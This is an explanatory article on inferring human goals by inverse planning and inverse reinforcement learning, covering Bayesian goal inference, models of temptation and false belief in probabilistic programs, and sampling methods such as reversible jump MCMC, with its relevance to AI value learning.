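# Inferring human goals by inverse planning over probabilistic programs with varying structure, and its prospects for AI value learning

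## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour?

Inverse planning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. An observer starts with a model of how people act on their goals, evaluates how well each candidate goal would explain the recorded actions, and ends with a probability for each candidate. Cognitive scientists have used the method to describe how people interpret one another's behaviour. AI researchers are interested in it because a machine that serves people has to find out what they want, and people rarely manage to write that down in full. The basic inference doesn't require a probabilistic program, but some of this work expresses the observer's model as one. Such a program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution that the observer can condition on data. Rival hypotheses about a person can then differ in structure, such as whether they include a false belief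 or a tendency to give in to temptation, as well as in parameter values.

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a walker stands and how the streets run. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, including states in which nobody has observed the agent. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning numbers to states or actions, and a goal is the special case that rewards reaching certain states. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for the subject, combines states, actions and a reward function with a rule for how actions change the state and, usually, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

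The planner is the process, possibly flawed, that turns an agent's reward function and beliefs into actions. The human model is the observer's full set of assumptions about how a person's goals, beliefs and planner produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumed link between reward and behaviour a "behavioural model" and point out that no algorithm can infer a reward function from behaviour without one.

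### Running a planner backwards

A planner runs forwards, from a goal to actions. Bayes' rule runs it backwards:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen the person act. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act as this person did, and it comes from the human model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies these two terms for every candidate goal, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

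Suppose the human model said that people always take the best available action. A single wrong turn would then have probability zero under the walker's true goal, and no later evidence could bring that goal back. Most work therefore assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational:

P(action a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the person in state s. Q(s, a), the value of action a, is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. The constant β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one. In between, people make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses.

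Economists call the same formula multinomial logit, and many of them interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that econometricians traditionally assume a person chooses optimally but knows things the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random to the observer.

Suppose a walker may be heading for a café or a doughnut shop, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each. Each step towards the café is worth 2 units more than the alternative if the café is the goal, and 2 units less if it isn't. With β = 1, a walker who wants the café steps that way with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a walker who wants doughnuts does so with probability 0.12. After one step towards the café, the probability that the café is the goal is therefore 0.88. A second step multiplies the odds by e² (about 7.4) again, which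 raises the probability to 0.98.

The conclusion also depends on what the observer assumed about the walker beforehand. If the observer had initially given the café a probability of only 0.1, the same two steps would raise it to 0.45 and then 0.86. If the observer had started with an even prior but assumed a more erratic walker, with β set to 0.5, the probability would rise only to 0.73 and then 0.88.

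### Do people reason this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this with animated mazes in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move across a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. The cover story was that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, extended up from the bottom edge of the grid. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The experimenters varied the position of C, the wall and the path to produce 99 animations.

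Participants judged the alien's path against the other paths it could have taken. The likelihood term makes the same comparison. When the wall was solid, walking around it was the shortest way to both A and B, and participants rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap, they rated B lower for the same walk, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

The researchers compared four accounts of these judgements. Three were inverse planning models that differed in the kind of goal they allowed: one fixed goal, a goal that can change, or a goal with a possible subgoal. The fourth was a simple heuristic that picks whatever the dot moved towards in its latest move. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants saw one alien make up to four trips and then judged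 which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The correlations with people's average judgements, cross-validated to guard against overfitting, were as follows.

| Account of the alien | Goal while watching | Goal in retrospect | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
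| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic does nearly as well as the best planning model, so the 0.97 is weaker evidence for that model than it may seem. The two make similar predictions on most paths, but differ when the latest steps are ambiguous and the earlier ones are not. When an alien had gone around a wall with a gap and was now moving in a direction that fitted A and B equally well, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them equal probability. In the third experiment, where people had to carry a goal over to a new situation, the heuristic did much worse than the planning model.

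No single kind of goal fits best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues also calculated which model made the aliens' paths most probable, and in each experiment it was the model that best matched people's judgements. They suggest that people infer the kind of goal along with the goal itself.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. The fixed-goal model doesn't allow for a change of goal, so it can only account for a detour as noise. It therefore needs a lower β, which represents a noisier alien.

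These figures measure only agreement with onlookers. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so there was no real person whose goal the onlookers could have got right. The models were also given the map, the cost of each move, and the assumption that the alien knew the map. And the researchers note that people may plan almost optimally when finding their way around a maze. Still, the approach has worked on richer tasks. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, a 2026 paper, participants judged which of two final arrangements an agent was trying to bring about, or which action it would take. A planning model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.88, significantly better than the alternatives.

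### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers and economists had already studied much the same problem. Rudolf Kalman worked on it in 1964 as inverse optimal control, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) briefly recounts, and econometricians have long estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the machine-learning version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In IRL, the task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds good behaviour.

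Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among reward functions, they used a heuristic that prefers one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put a prior over reward functions, used a Boltzmann-type likelihood, and kept the whole posterior distribution instead of picking a single answer. This is the same calculation as in the café example, but with a wider choice of wants.

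Inverse planning and IRL therefore overlap heavily, and some writers treat them as one approach that two communities name differently. Researchers who distinguish them tend to do so on the grounds given in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, another 2026 paper, that inverse planning also models the hidden thinking that leads from a reward function to an action. For instance, an observer may want to know what the walker believes about opening hours.

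Both face the same computational problem. The likelihood contains Q, which depends on everything the agent might do later, so the observer has to solve a planning problem before scoring a candidate. One standard method starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly updates each guess from the values of the states that could follow, until the values settle. Each round of updates takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Rawat and Rust also point out how fast the number of states grows. A situation with ten variables, each divided into ten levels, has ten billion states. In the standard versions, the observer solves the planning problem again for each candidate, so three marked goals require three solutions. If the reward function can assign any number to any square, there is no such short list of candidates.

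Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm avoids some of this computation by moving between neighbouring reward functions and repairing the old policy instead of computing a new one. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by searching over Q-values directly. The reward for an action can then be computed in one step, as its optimal Q-value minus the discounted expected value of the best action in the next state. Using a neural network to represent the uncertainty, their method learned from raw pixels in Atari games, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. The method assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, so it can't be used unchanged with a more complex model of human behaviour.

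### Value learning, and why not just copy people?

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want from evidence and act on what it learns. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asks how a machine could reliably learn what to value and act as its operators intended. Soares considers writing the values down by hand unpromising. An instruction to cure cancer without harming the patient does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects, and if the operators patch one loophole, the system still searches for another. Goal inference addresses only the problem of working out what the operators meant, and Soares notes that a system could do this exactly and still have no reason to act accordingly.

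Behaviour is one of several sources of evidence about what people want. Another is their stated preferences, which developers use to train reward models. A system that observes people could also imitate them without inferring their goals, which is simpler and, for some purposes, enough. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm can perform close to an expert's level, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. In such applications, a wrong account of what the expert wants does no harm as long as the behaviour is right.

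A system that imitates a person repeats their mistakes. The walker who wants the café steps the wrong way 12% of the time, and a faithful imitation does too. A system that has inferred the goal can take the right step every time. Rohin Shah distinguishes the two on this basis in the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018): imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that has learned what people care about could exceed it.

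Goals also carry over to new situations better than habits do. If the street to the café closes, a system that has inferred the goal can plan a new route, whereas a record of past steps is of little use. Google Maps already does something similar, in what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

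To do better than the person, a system has to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, and it relies on the planner in its human model to identify them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a 2025 paper, states the assumption behind most IRL, which is that people act effectively to get what they want. The Boltzmann-rational model relaxes this assumption by allowing mistakes, but it treats them as independent of one another and spread more or less evenly around the best choice.

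*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. An observer who treats human error only as random noise will misjudge what this person wants. The paper therefore builds systematic biases, such as temptation, into its model of the human.

With the same numbers as for the walker, smoking is worth 2 units more than abstaining to someone who wants to smoke and 2 units less to someone who wants to quit. If the person smokes at ten out of ten chances, the odds that they want to smoke are about 485 million to one at β = 1. Assuming that the person is more erratic hardly helps. Even at β = 0, where someone who wants to quit smokes half the time, the probability of smoking ten times out of ten is about one in a thousand, compared with 0.28 for a contented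 smoker at β = 1. The observer will correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow but be wrong about what they want. Watching for longer makes the error worse, because each further cigarette multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 1.

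## How can the structure of a program depend on the hypothesis about a person?

To understand the smoker who wants to quit, an observer needs a model of planning with a variable that the Boltzmann-rational model lacks, because someone who gives in to temptation puts extra weight on immediate rewards. Other failings need different kinds of additions, since a false belief is a probability distribution over states of the world, while impatience is a rule for shrinking rewards according to how far off they are. *What are biases anyway*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the point that what people call biases can have very different type signatures, meaning that they take different kinds of input and produce different kinds of output. To compare such accounts of a person, an observer has to fit them all into one model, which a probabilistic program makes fairly easy.

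### Sampling, conditioning and traces

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two extra instructions, which van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, call sample and observe. Sample draws a value at random from a distribution. Observe takes a value that somebody has actually recorded and scores how probable it was under a distribution, which conditions the program on the data. Here is a program for the walker who may want the café or the doughnut shop:

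```
 1  goal = sample(café: 0.5, doughnuts: 0.5)
 2  β = sample(0.5, 1 or 2, equally likely)
 3  type = sample(noisy: 0.7, short-sighted: 0.3)
 4  if type is noisy:
 5      policy = plan(goal, β)
 6  else:
 7      k = sample(1 to 10, equally likely)
 8      policy = plan_with_discounting(goal, β, k)
 9  for each recorded state and action:
10      observe(action, under policy in that state)
11  return goal
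```

Line 5 calls the Boltzmann-rational planner. Line 8 calls a planner that discounts later rewards, more steeply the larger k is.

Each run of the program produces an execution trace, which records every random choice. One run might produce the trace "goal = café, β = 1, type = noisy". Another might produce "goal = café, β = 2, type = short-sighted, k = 4", which has an extra entry. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference* (Wood, van de Meent and Mansinghka, 2014) defines the probability of a trace together with the data as a product of one factor for each random choice and one for each observation. The choices in the noisy trace contribute 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.7, or about 0.117. Those in the short-sighted trace contribute 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.3 × 1/10, or 0.005. Line 10 then multiplies each product by the probability that a person with those traits would take the recorded steps.

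The simplest way to condition a program on data is to guess and check. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, write the procedure in three lines: run the model, return the result if it agrees with the evidence, and otherwise start again. An observer can apply this to the walker who took two steps towards the café, with β fixed at 1 and no short-sighted option. In 1,000 runs, about 500 simulated walkers want the café, and about 388 of them take both steps towards it. Of the 500 who want doughnuts, only about 7 take both steps towards the café. The observer discards all the other runs, leaving about 395. The café is the goal in 388 of these, or 0.98, as Bayes' rule gave.

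Guessing and checking quickly becomes slow as the number of recorded steps grows. If each step has a probability of one half, only one run in 1,024 will match all ten steps of a ten-step record, on average. A common improvement is to keep every run and weight it by how probable it makes the recorded actions.

### How does this differ from a fixed network?

Statisticians often draw a model as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow into it from every variable on which it directly depends. The diagram stays the same whatever values the variables take. Wood and colleagues point out that a programmer can express any such model as a program that has the same variables and dependencies in every run. A program that branches on a random choice can have different variables and dependencies in different runs, as in the example above, where a noisy walker has no k.

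With only two branches, the difference is mostly convenience. A statistician could draw a network with a permanent node for k and have the policy ignore it when the walker is noisy. The simpler of the two languages that van de Meent and colleagues describe forbids functions from calling themselves, and a compiler can turn any program in that language into a finite network by laying out all the branches in advance. Methods that work on the network evaluate both branches, while methods that run the program evaluate only the branch it takes.

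The correspondence no longer holds when programs use recursion. One of their examples draws a number from a Poisson distribution, which can produce any whole number from zero upwards, and then flips that many coins. No finite network has enough nodes for all the coins the program might flip. The same problem arises if the walker has an unknown number of errands, each with its own location and urgency.

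Goodman and colleagues state a theorem that these languages, with recursion, can express any probability distribution that a computer can calculate. So if a hypothesis about a person is precise enough to compute, a program can probably express it. Inference is the hard part, because the guess-and-check procedure works for every such program in principle but can take a very long time.

### What can vary from one hypothesis to another?

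Most obviously, the list of variables can vary. *Divide, Conquer, and Combine* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines a program's path as the sequence of sample instructions that a run passes through. A program has stochastic support if that sequence differs between runs. The paper's ten-line example draws a number, then one more if the first was negative or two more if it wasn't, so its traces contain two or three numbers. The walker program also has two paths. One passes through the sample instructions on lines 1, 2 and 3, and the other continues to line 7. The choice between café and doughnuts doesn't create a new path, because the program executes the same lines either way.

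Small edits to a program can change this list substantially. Line 1 draws the goal once, before the loop, so the walker has a single goal throughout. If the programmer moved that line inside the loop, a record of 20 steps would contain 20 goals, one for each step. Baker and colleagues' model of a goal that can change falls between these two cases.

Programs about people can also add variables as new people or events come up. Goodman and colleagues describe a program for reasoning about tug-of-war, in which every player has a fixed strength but may be lazy in a given match. Nobody has to specify the number of players or matches beforehand. Each new match adds a laziness variable for each person pulling. A player's defeat is weaker evidence about their strength if they probably weren't trying.

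Even a variable that appears on two paths can mean something different on each. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts data points into clusters. Knowing the best centre for the first cluster when there is only one doesn't help much in placing it when there are two. Similarly, the best value of β in the maze experiments depended on whether the alien's goal could change. An observer therefore can't estimate how erratic someone is under one account of the person and reuse that number under another.

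The dependencies between variables can vary too. In a deliberately naive program for eye colour by Goodman and colleagues, a person's eye colour is random one time in ten. Otherwise the program flips a coin to decide whether to copy the mother's or the father's. Whether Bob's eye colour depends on his mother's therefore differs from run to run. A model of the walker might treat beliefs the same way, so that the walker's opinion about whether the café is open comes from a sign in the window on some runs and from a friend's remark on others.

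Finally, a program can write another program. An example from van de Meent and colleagues generates arithmetic formulas. At each position it writes a digit with probability 0.4, the symbol x with probability 0.3, or an operation such as addition with probability 0.3, and each operation opens two new positions to fill. Each position leads to 0.6 new ones on average, so the formulas average 2.5 positions, but they have no maximum length. The output is source code, which the program can then run and compare with data. If a goal is an expression of this sort, the hypotheses can include "go to the café, but only after posting the letter" even if nobody listed that goal in advance. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) goes further and represents a person's whole way of behaving as a generated program, which the observer weights by Bayesian inference.

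### How much weight does each path get?

The posterior over traces follows from the product rule above. Write γ(x) for the product that belongs to trace x, including both its random choices and the recorded actions. Add up γ(x) over all the traces on path k and call the total Z_k. (For continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral.) Dividing each γ(x) on the path by Z_k gives π_k, which is what the observer would conclude if they were certain that the person belonged on path k. Every trace lies on exactly one path, so the full posterior is

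π = Σ_k (Z_k / Σ_l Z_l) π_k

The observer draws a separate conclusion for each path, then averages them with weights proportional to Z_k. Any probabilistic program splits up this way, as *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) notes, though the number of paths may be infinite.

Z_k itself has two parts:

Z_k = P_k × E_k

P_k is the prior probability that a run takes path k. E_k is the evidence for the path, the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the ways the path's other random choices could turn out. The total factors like this because each γ(x) is the probability of the choices in x times the probability of the actions given those choices. The choice probabilities on path k add up to P_k. Factoring P_k out of the sum leaves choice probabilities that add up to 1, so the remaining sum is a weighted average of the action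 probabilities, which is E_k.

Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, point out that taking a weighted average over a program's paths is what statisticians call Bayesian model averaging, with each path treated as a separate model. They also warn that the weights can be overconfident when none of the paths is right.

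Suppose the walker has been seen at the doughnut shop more often than at the café, and the program's two paths give the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Path | Prior | Evidence | Prior × evidence | Weight | Probability that the walker prefers the café |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy chooser | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Short-sighted discounter | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

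The overall probability that the walker prefers the café is 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.9, or about 0.65. An observer whose model contained only the noisy chooser would have put it at 0.1 and concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts. Adding the second path reverses the conclusion, although the observer has seen nothing new. But if the observer had given short-sightedness a prior below one in six, doughnuts would still have been the better guess.

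### Why don't the most complicated hypotheses always win?

The short-sighted path has an extra variable, k, which gives it more ways to fit the record. The evidence for a path is an average over its traces, so values of k that fit badly lower it. If the observer instead scored each path by its best-fitting trace, extra variables would never lower the score.

For example, suppose two of the ten values of k give the recorded walk a probability of 0.5 and the other eight make it practically impossible. The evidence is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, as in the table. Now suppose line 7 had allowed any whole number from 1 to 100, and only the same two values fit the walk. They would fit as well as before, but the evidence would fall to 0.01. The weight of the short-sighted path would drop to 0.18, and the probability that the walker prefers the café to 0.24.

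A variable lowers the evidence for a path when it has to take just the right value, so the penalty doesn't depend on how many variables the path has. If k made no difference to the walker's behaviour, every value would fit equally well and the average would be the same as without k. The penalty is helpful when the observer has good reasons for the range of k, but awkward when the range is arbitrary. Few people would have a firm opinion on whether k should stop at 10 or at 100, and in this example that choice determines which goal the observer infers.

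A program's paths can also be weighted wrongly when they score different kinds of data. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) gives the example of a program that flips a fair coin, then observes two continuous measurements on one branch but only one on the other. All the measurements come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so each has a probability density of 1, and the usual scoring rule leaves the branches at 50:50. This treats densities as if they were probabilities. If each measurement is accurate to within a small margin ε, the probability of matching two measurements is proportional to ε², while the probability of matching one is proportional to ε. As ε approaches zero, the probability of the branch with one measurement therefore approaches 1.

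The walker program would run into this problem if the short-sighted branch also scored walking speed and the noisy branch didn't. If the recorded speed had a density of 1 per metre per second, the weights in the table would stay the same. Measured in kilometres per hour, the same speed has a density of about 0.28. This change of units alone would lower the weight of the short-sighted path from 0.68 to 0.37, and the probability that the walker prefers the café from 0.65 to 0.40. The version above avoids this because both branches score the same recorded steps. According to Saad, widely used languages such as Stan, Pyro and Gen follow the usual scoring rule, so the programmer has to make sure that the branches are comparable.

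### Temptation as a program

Evans and colleagues wrote their model of temptation and false beliefs in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript.

They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Suppose that k is 1 and a step is a day. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

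The exponential discounting in standard models never produces such a reversal. It multiplies a reward by the same factor for every day of delay, so two options keep their ranking as they draw nearer. No other kind of discounting has this property. Much behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

A hyperbolic discounter's actions depend on whether it foresees that its preferences will change. Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining the gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With the discount parameter k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 to an agent at home, so joining and exercising looks worthwhile. Once the agent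 has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and it would rather go home. A Naive agent doesn't foresee this change, so it joins the gym and never exercises, while a Sophisticated agent foresees it and doesn't join.

In the program that Evans and colleagues wrote, the two agents differ by one argument in one function call. Here it is in simplified form:

```
choose(state, d):
    pick each action with probability proportional to
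        exp(β × value(state, action, d))

value(state, action, d):
    if state is final: return 0
    reward = utility(state, action) / (1 + k × d)
    next_state = result of taking action in state
    next_action = choose(next_state, d + 1)     # Naive
               or choose(next_state, 0)         # Sophisticated
    return reward + average of
        value(next_state, next_action, d + 1)
```

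The two functions call each other. To choose an action, the agent computes the value of each possible action, which depends on what the agent will choose afterwards. The recursion ends when the agent reaches a final state, such as a restaurant.

The variable d records how far ahead the agent is looking, and it is 0 when the agent actually acts. The Naive agent passes d + 1 to its imagined future self, so that self still discounts rewards by their delay from today and sticks to today's plan. The Sophisticated agent passes 0, so its imagined self values nearby rewards at close to full strength, as the real future self will. An observer can't in general turn one agent into the other by adjusting β or k, because their choices depend on different things.

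The model represents an agent's beliefs, including false ones, as probabilities over possible states of the world. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes its surroundings, and uses them to calculate the expected value of each action. An agent that is wrongly confident that a restaurant is open can therefore plan perfectly well and still walk to a closed restaurant.

The observer then infers all of this together. Each hypothesis specifies the agent's beliefs, its utilities for the restaurants (which this account calls rewards), its k and β, and its type. The type determines whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is Naive or Sophisticated.

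### What does the model infer?

Two examples show how these pieces interact. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Another branch of the doughnut shop is nearer to where she started, so if she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have had them sooner. Beth wants the same things as Alice but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shops.

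If Alice knows about all the restaurants, the model implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the doughnuts on the way. Some invented numbers show how narrow this range of values for the café can be. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10, k is 1, and there is no noise. Alice starts three steps from the nearer doughnut shop and six from the café, and the other doughnut shop is on her way, two steps before the café. At the start, doughnuts are discounted to 10/4 and the café to a seventh of its value, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 17.5. At the second doughnut shop, doughnuts are worth the full 10 and the café is discounted to a third of its value, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 30. If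 the observer first thought the café could be worth anything from 0 to 100, only an eighth of that range explains her walk.

Similarly, Beth must like the café enough to make the detour worthwhile, but if she liked it much more, she could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in.

Beth's walk could have a different explanation if her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. Perhaps she was heading there, found it shut and settled for the café. In the model, what we can infer from the walk about her taste for noodles depends on what she believed. If she was confident that the shop was open, the walk is best explained by her liking noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether she likes them.

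In one example, the same person makes three trips, choosing doughnuts twice and the café once. The café trip is Beth's walk, including the detour. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the person prefers the café, because the detour is hard to explain unless the person was avoiding temptation, and someone who avoids temptation will sometimes also give in to it. The probability is higher if the observer starts out thinking that very noisy behaviour is less likely. Counting choices would instead suggest that the person prefers doughnuts. So does a version of the model without time inconsistency, which can only explain the detour as noise, so its predictions of what the person will do next are very uncertain.

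Modelling temptation can reverse a conclusion, as it does here, but a probability of 0.59 is not much better than even odds, so the new conclusion isn't secure. It also depends on what "prefers" means. Evans and colleagues count the café as preferred if its utility is higher before discounting, which gives the person's judgement when planning at home priority over their judgement outside the doughnut shop. Skalse and Abate observe that once preferences reverse over time, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. The model can infer that someone discounts hyperbolically, but the programmer chose which of the two judgements counts as what the person really wants.

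### Do people explain behaviour in the same way?

Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. For Alice, the highest-rated explanation was that she had given in to temptation, and for Beth that she had avoided it. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk scored lower.

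In the second experiment, participants no longer saw earlier trips, and the walker might have false beliefs. 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Most answers matched something the model could represent. One participant suggested that Alice hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop, and another that Beth had been heading for noodles.

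For both walks, the same three explanations ranked highest for the model and the participants. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both, the reverse of the first experiment. The model's score for each explanation was its evidence, E_k in the notation above, so needing just the right values directly lowered the score. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if her liking for the café falls within a narrow range, while a belief that the nearer shop was closed explains it much more easily.

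In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and judged which restaurant the person preferred. The café was favoured in 54% of the judgements, close to the model's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result supports the claim that people don't just count choices more strongly than the claim that they favour the café.

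As in the maze studies, the researchers drew the walks themselves, so the results measure only agreement with onlookers. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard of comparison is a priority for future work.

The inference was also small in scale. The researchers replaced each continuous variable with a grid of values and scored every combination exactly, reusing intermediate results to save time. Every hypothesis had the same list of entries, including one for k even if the agent didn't discount, so the structural choice was a single variable with three settings: no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated.

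Enumeration works well on that scale, but the number of possible agents grows quickly. With five numerical variables, ten grid values for each and three agent types, there are 300,000 agents to score. One more bias with its own strength variable would make it 3 million. If the hypotheses contain different variables, or an unlimited number of them, no single grid covers every hypothesis, so the observer needs an algorithm that can move between paths.

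## How is a posterior computed when rival hypotheses have different variables?

Evans and colleagues could score every hypothesis on a grid because all their hypotheses had the same variables. When hypotheses are too numerous or too varied to score this way, the observer can sample instead. A sampling algorithm produces traces roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, so the share of traces in which the goal is the café estimates the probability that the person wants it.

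Many samplers explore by small steps. If β and k were continuous in the walker program, a sampler could change them slightly and tend to keep the changes that explain the walk better. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a popular method for continuous variables, uses the gradient, which measures how the density changes with each variable. Neither technique can turn a noisy walker into a short-sighted one, because there are no intermediate planners to step through and a noisy trace has no k for a gradient to adjust.

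Comparing a trace that has k with one that doesn't is also misleading. If we ignore the goal for now and assume that the recorded steps have a likelihood of 0.02 on the noisy path and 0.10 on the short-sighted path, whatever the values of β and k, a single noisy trace is 4.7 times as probable as a single short-sighted one. But there are ten short-sighted traces for every noisy one, so the short-sighted path is more probable overall.

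If k is continuous, the comparison also depends on k's units, as it did with walking speed. Measuring k per hour instead of per minute divides the density of every short-sighted trace by 60 but doesn't change the density of the noisy traces.

### Metropolis–Hastings

The standard remedy builds on Metropolis–Hastings, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC algorithm produces a chain of traces, each generated from the one before. Write γ(x) for the probability of trace x together with the recorded actions, as before, and q(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x. Each round of Metropolis–Hastings then has three steps:

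1. Draw a candidate x′ from the proposal q(x′ | x).
2. Compute the ratio r = [γ(x′) × q(x | x′)] / [γ(x) × q(x′ | x)].
3. If r is at least 1, move to x′. Otherwise move to x′ with probability r, and stay at x if the move fails.

The algorithm never needs the total probability of the data, because it would appear in both halves of the ratio and cancel.

In the example of the walker who took two steps towards the café, with β fixed at 1 and no short-sighted option, the proposal is always the other goal. The two steps are about 55 times as probable if the goal is the café as they are if it is doughnuts, so the chain always accepts a move from doughnuts to the café and accepts the opposite move about one time in 55. In the long run it moves equally often in each direction, so it must spend about 0.98 of its time on the café goal, which matches the probability Bayes' rule gave.

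### Jumping to a path with another variable

In 1995 the statistician Peter Green extended Metropolis–Hastings to hypotheses with different numbers of variables. His method, reversible jump MCMC, adds the missing variables before comparing the hypotheses. To move from the noisy path to the short-sighted one, the sampler first draws a value for k. The noisy trace and k together have as many variables as a short-sighted trace, so the sampler can convert either into the other without losing information. The return move discards k.

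The general rule, which van Assen and Hinne (2026), in *Anchored Reversible Jump Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out, multiplies four factors:

r = [γ(x′) / γ(x)] × [j(back) / j(there)] × [g(u′) / g(u)] × |J|

Here j is the probability of attempting a jump in each direction. The spare variables are u for the forward jump and u′ for the reverse jump, and g is the density from which the sampler draws them. If a move needs no spare variables, its g is 1. The Jacobian factor |J| measures how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space of continuous variables.

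For the walker, suppose that the sampler attempts jumps equally often each way and draws k from its prior, p(k). It copies k into the trace unchanged, so |J| is 1, and β keeps its value. The ratio is

r = [0.3 × p(k) × 0.10] / [0.7 × 0.02] × 1 / p(k) = 2.1

The prior density of k cancels, along with its units. Since 2.1 is more than 1, the sampler always accepts the jump. It accepts the reverse jump with probability 1/r, or 0.47. The chain therefore spends 1 / (1 + 0.47), or 0.68, of its time on the short-sighted path, which is the path's posterior weight from the earlier table. The observer gets this weight by counting visits, without calculating the evidence for either path.

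The stretching factor matters when a jump does more than copy values. Suppose a walker has one errand with urgency w, and a jump splits it into two errands with urgencies w − u and w + u. A small square of (w, u) values becomes a region with twice the area, so |J| is 2. If the programmer leaves this factor out, the chain will converge to the wrong probabilities without any sign of an error.

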